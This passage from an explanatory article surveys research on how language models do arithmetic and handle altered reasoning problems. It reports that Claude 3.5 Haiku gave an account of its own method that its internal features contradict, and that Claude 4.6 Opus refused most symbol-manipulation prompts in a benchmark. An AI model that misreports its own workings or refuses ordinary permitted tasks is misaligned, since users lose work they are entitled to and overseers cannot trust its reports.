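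Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. About 200 neurons in each of these layers (1.5%) were enough to get most calculations right. Many respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active in subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

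Rough rules can give an exact answer when enough of them overlap. Here is a simplified example for 226 − 68:

| Rules applied so far | Answers that fit |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| It also ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

The real neurons each add a little to the scores of certain answers instead of ruling others out, and the model gives the answer with the highest total.

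The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to a pattern that people can describe. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time, accuracy on calculations with that pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other calculations fell by less. The drop was only partial because each answer depends on several patterns.

Llama 3 8B still got some calculations wrong. These calculations matched more of the neurons' patterns on average than the correct ones did, although Nikankin and colleagues had first suspected that they matched too few. The neurons gave the right answer slightly less support in these cases. A larger set of rules than the model's might be right on every input.

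The researchers also tracked the neurons through the training of Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint with good arithmetic accuracy, to step 143,000. The final set of heuristics built up gradually. At every checkpoint, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, so they found no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method.

### Parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

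Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model, replacing its MLP neurons with 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to one recognisable pattern. They traced how these features affect one another, then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test their findings.

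For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run in parallel:

- A rough path combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- An exact path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, and it needs no separate step for the carry. The rough path resembles the small addition models of Zhao and colleagues, whose answers were close to the true sum long before every digit was right.

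When the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But its features showed the same two parallel paths as before, so a model's description of its own method is poor evidence of what it computed.

The same components also work in very different contexts. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active when the model predicted the year of a journal article, because the volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ended in 9. Replacing it with the feature for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. This reuse is similar to that in the small transformer that used a single adding circuit for both plain numbers and variables.

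Lindsey and colleagues also found a model chaining two facts. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". A direct link from Dallas to Austin also contributed, so the model used both two-hop reasoning and a shortcut. The model may have seen these facts combined many times, so the experiment does not show whether it could chain two facts it had only seen separately.

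Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are success cases. The approximate copy also misses part of what the model does.

Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that calculates several remainders at once. For 6 + 8, it calculates the remainders when 14 is divided by 2, 5 and 10, which are 0, 4 and 4. This is close to the strategy McCracken and colleagues proposed for small networks. Together, these studies suggest that language models often add by combining several partial results instead of working through the digits in order.

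### Two earlier disputes

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues, became a standard reference for the claim that language models only imitate reasoning. The researchers turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 new versions of each by changing names and numbers. All 25 models tested scored consistently lower on the new versions. In a further test, adding one irrelevant clause to the questions cut accuracy by up to 65%.

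Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the main comparison on 20 of the open models. The original set has only 100 questions, so a model with a true accuracy of 80% would typically score about 4 percentage points above or below that by chance. They therefore used a statistical model that estimates the effect of the new wording while allowing templates to differ in difficulty. The change in accuracy was statistically significant for only 8 of the 20 models.

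They also found that the new versions contain larger numbers, contrary to the original paper's claims. They measured this by adding the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. A question with the numbers 20 and 5 scores 2, and one with 200 and 50 scores 4. Accounting for this removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases.

A test with 100 templates can easily miss a small drop, so a result that is not significant does not prove that there was none. The scores of so many models fell that there is some evidence of a real effect. But all the models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions were slightly easier than the new versions, every score would tend to fall. The retest also covers only names and numbers, so the finding that scores dropped sharply when irrelevant clauses were added still holds for the models of that time.

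A second dispute began in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, by researchers at Apple. They gave puzzles to models that write long reasoning before they answer, and accuracy fell to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n discs. Critics replied that the models had to write out every move, and that 15 discs take 32,767 moves, more than the models could fit into one answer. They also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

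These objections undermine the results for the largest puzzles, but not the whole paper. It also reports that the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed, even though they had room to write more. Output limits do not obviously explain this decline.

### Altered problems in 2026

More recent tests show large differences between models. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. Most of the changes disturb the text of a problem and leave the mathematics alone. These were the average drops in accuracy:

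| Model | Average drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 47% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 52% |
| Nemotron-7B | 53% |

The figure for Claude 4.6 Opus is not directly comparable with the others, because that model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. A refusal lowers the score but does not show that the model could not solve the problem. All the models performed relatively well when the benchmark replaced words with synonyms.

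*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) reuses the 100 questions behind *GSM-Symbolic* and applies seven kinds of change to them at increasing strength. The stronger models mostly handled new formats and paraphrases. When the questions contained distracting information, performance collapsed only for GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model.

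Typing errors caused more trouble. According to *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the largest drop among the frontier systems tested, losing an average of 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode, which writes out reasoning before the answer. GSM8K was the most vulnerable task. These drops are weak evidence of a compositional shortcut, since a mistyped word or number can remove information that even a solver with a good method needs.

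Tools do not always make a model more robust. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), a model was less robust to changes in *GSM-Symbolic* questions when it wrote a program to solve them than when it reasoned in words. Running a program offered little benefit because the arithmetic was easy enough to do without one. If the model misread the question, running the program accurately still gave the wrong answer.

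### Why new, hard problems are better evidence

GSM8K has been public since 2021, so a recent model may have trained on its questions and answers. Even if it has not, it has probably seen many questions built in the same way. A high score could therefore come from memory or from a rule that works only for familiar types of question.

A model cannot simply recall the answer to a problem written after its training, and crude rules are less likely to succeed if the problem is also hard. To solve 90% of problems that take 50 steps each, a model must get about 99.8% of the steps right, unless it notices and corrects its mistakes. Guessing rarely works on the AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

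The altered AIME problems are hard, but the originals were public before the 2026 models came out. GPT-5.4's drop of 3% is therefore good evidence that it can handle altered text, but weaker evidence that it solved the problems from scratch. *GSM-SEM* (2026) gives a way to generate new versions of GSM8K questions without changing their answers, so researchers don't have to work out new ones. But a model that recognised the original question and recalled its answer would also pass this test.

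A high score on new, hard problems would leave some questions open. A new problem may need only a method the model has practised on problems described differently. Llama 3 8B, for example, got better at predicting the output of programs after fine-tuning on equivalent ones. Competitions are also too short to reveal rare failures. Two years of the AIME contain 60 problems, and a model whose method fails on 1% of such problems would have a 55% chance of getting through all 60 without one of these failures. The score also would not show how the model finds its answers.

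### When scale helps

Larger models trained on more data might learn the true rule because it takes less capacity than memorising every combination. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found support for this in multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. Each task combines a few modules, which are tables of weights, from a fixed set. The weighted sum of the chosen tables defines a small network whose outputs the model must predict. The researchers left some combinations out of training and tested the model on those.

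Accuracy on combinations left out of training improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger models. When each task combined three of 16 modules, the best models were almost perfectly accurate on unseen tasks, whether the task description was a sentence, a list of numbers or a set of examples. The number of training tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks.

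Redhardt and colleagues prove that a network can approximate all the tasks, to a given precision, with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. The number of combinations grows much faster, from 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16 to 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32. As with chained facts, memorising therefore comes to need a far larger network than the general solution does. They do not prove that gradient descent will find the general solution.

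The benefit of scale also depends on what the training data cover:

- Every module has to appear in training.
- The modules must not split into groups that never mix. If A appears only with B, and C only with D, the data do not determine what A and C do together.
- No module should be very rare. Accuracy fell when a few modules seldom appeared, but it did no harm when a few were especially common.

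These results are consistent with the failure of direct models on chains of random maps, where larger models did no better. The modules here add together, so none of them depends on another's result. The learning order also stayed the same when Zhao and colleagues trained larger models on addition.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that vision models generalised better when their training images covered more combinations of concepts, and that this variety mattered more than the amount of data. Pretrained vision models did better than chance on new combinations, but far from perfectly.

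Nobody can yet say which modules a language model's training text contains or how well that text covers their combinations. Redhardt and colleagues therefore used synthetic tasks, and they leave open which real training data would meet their conditions.
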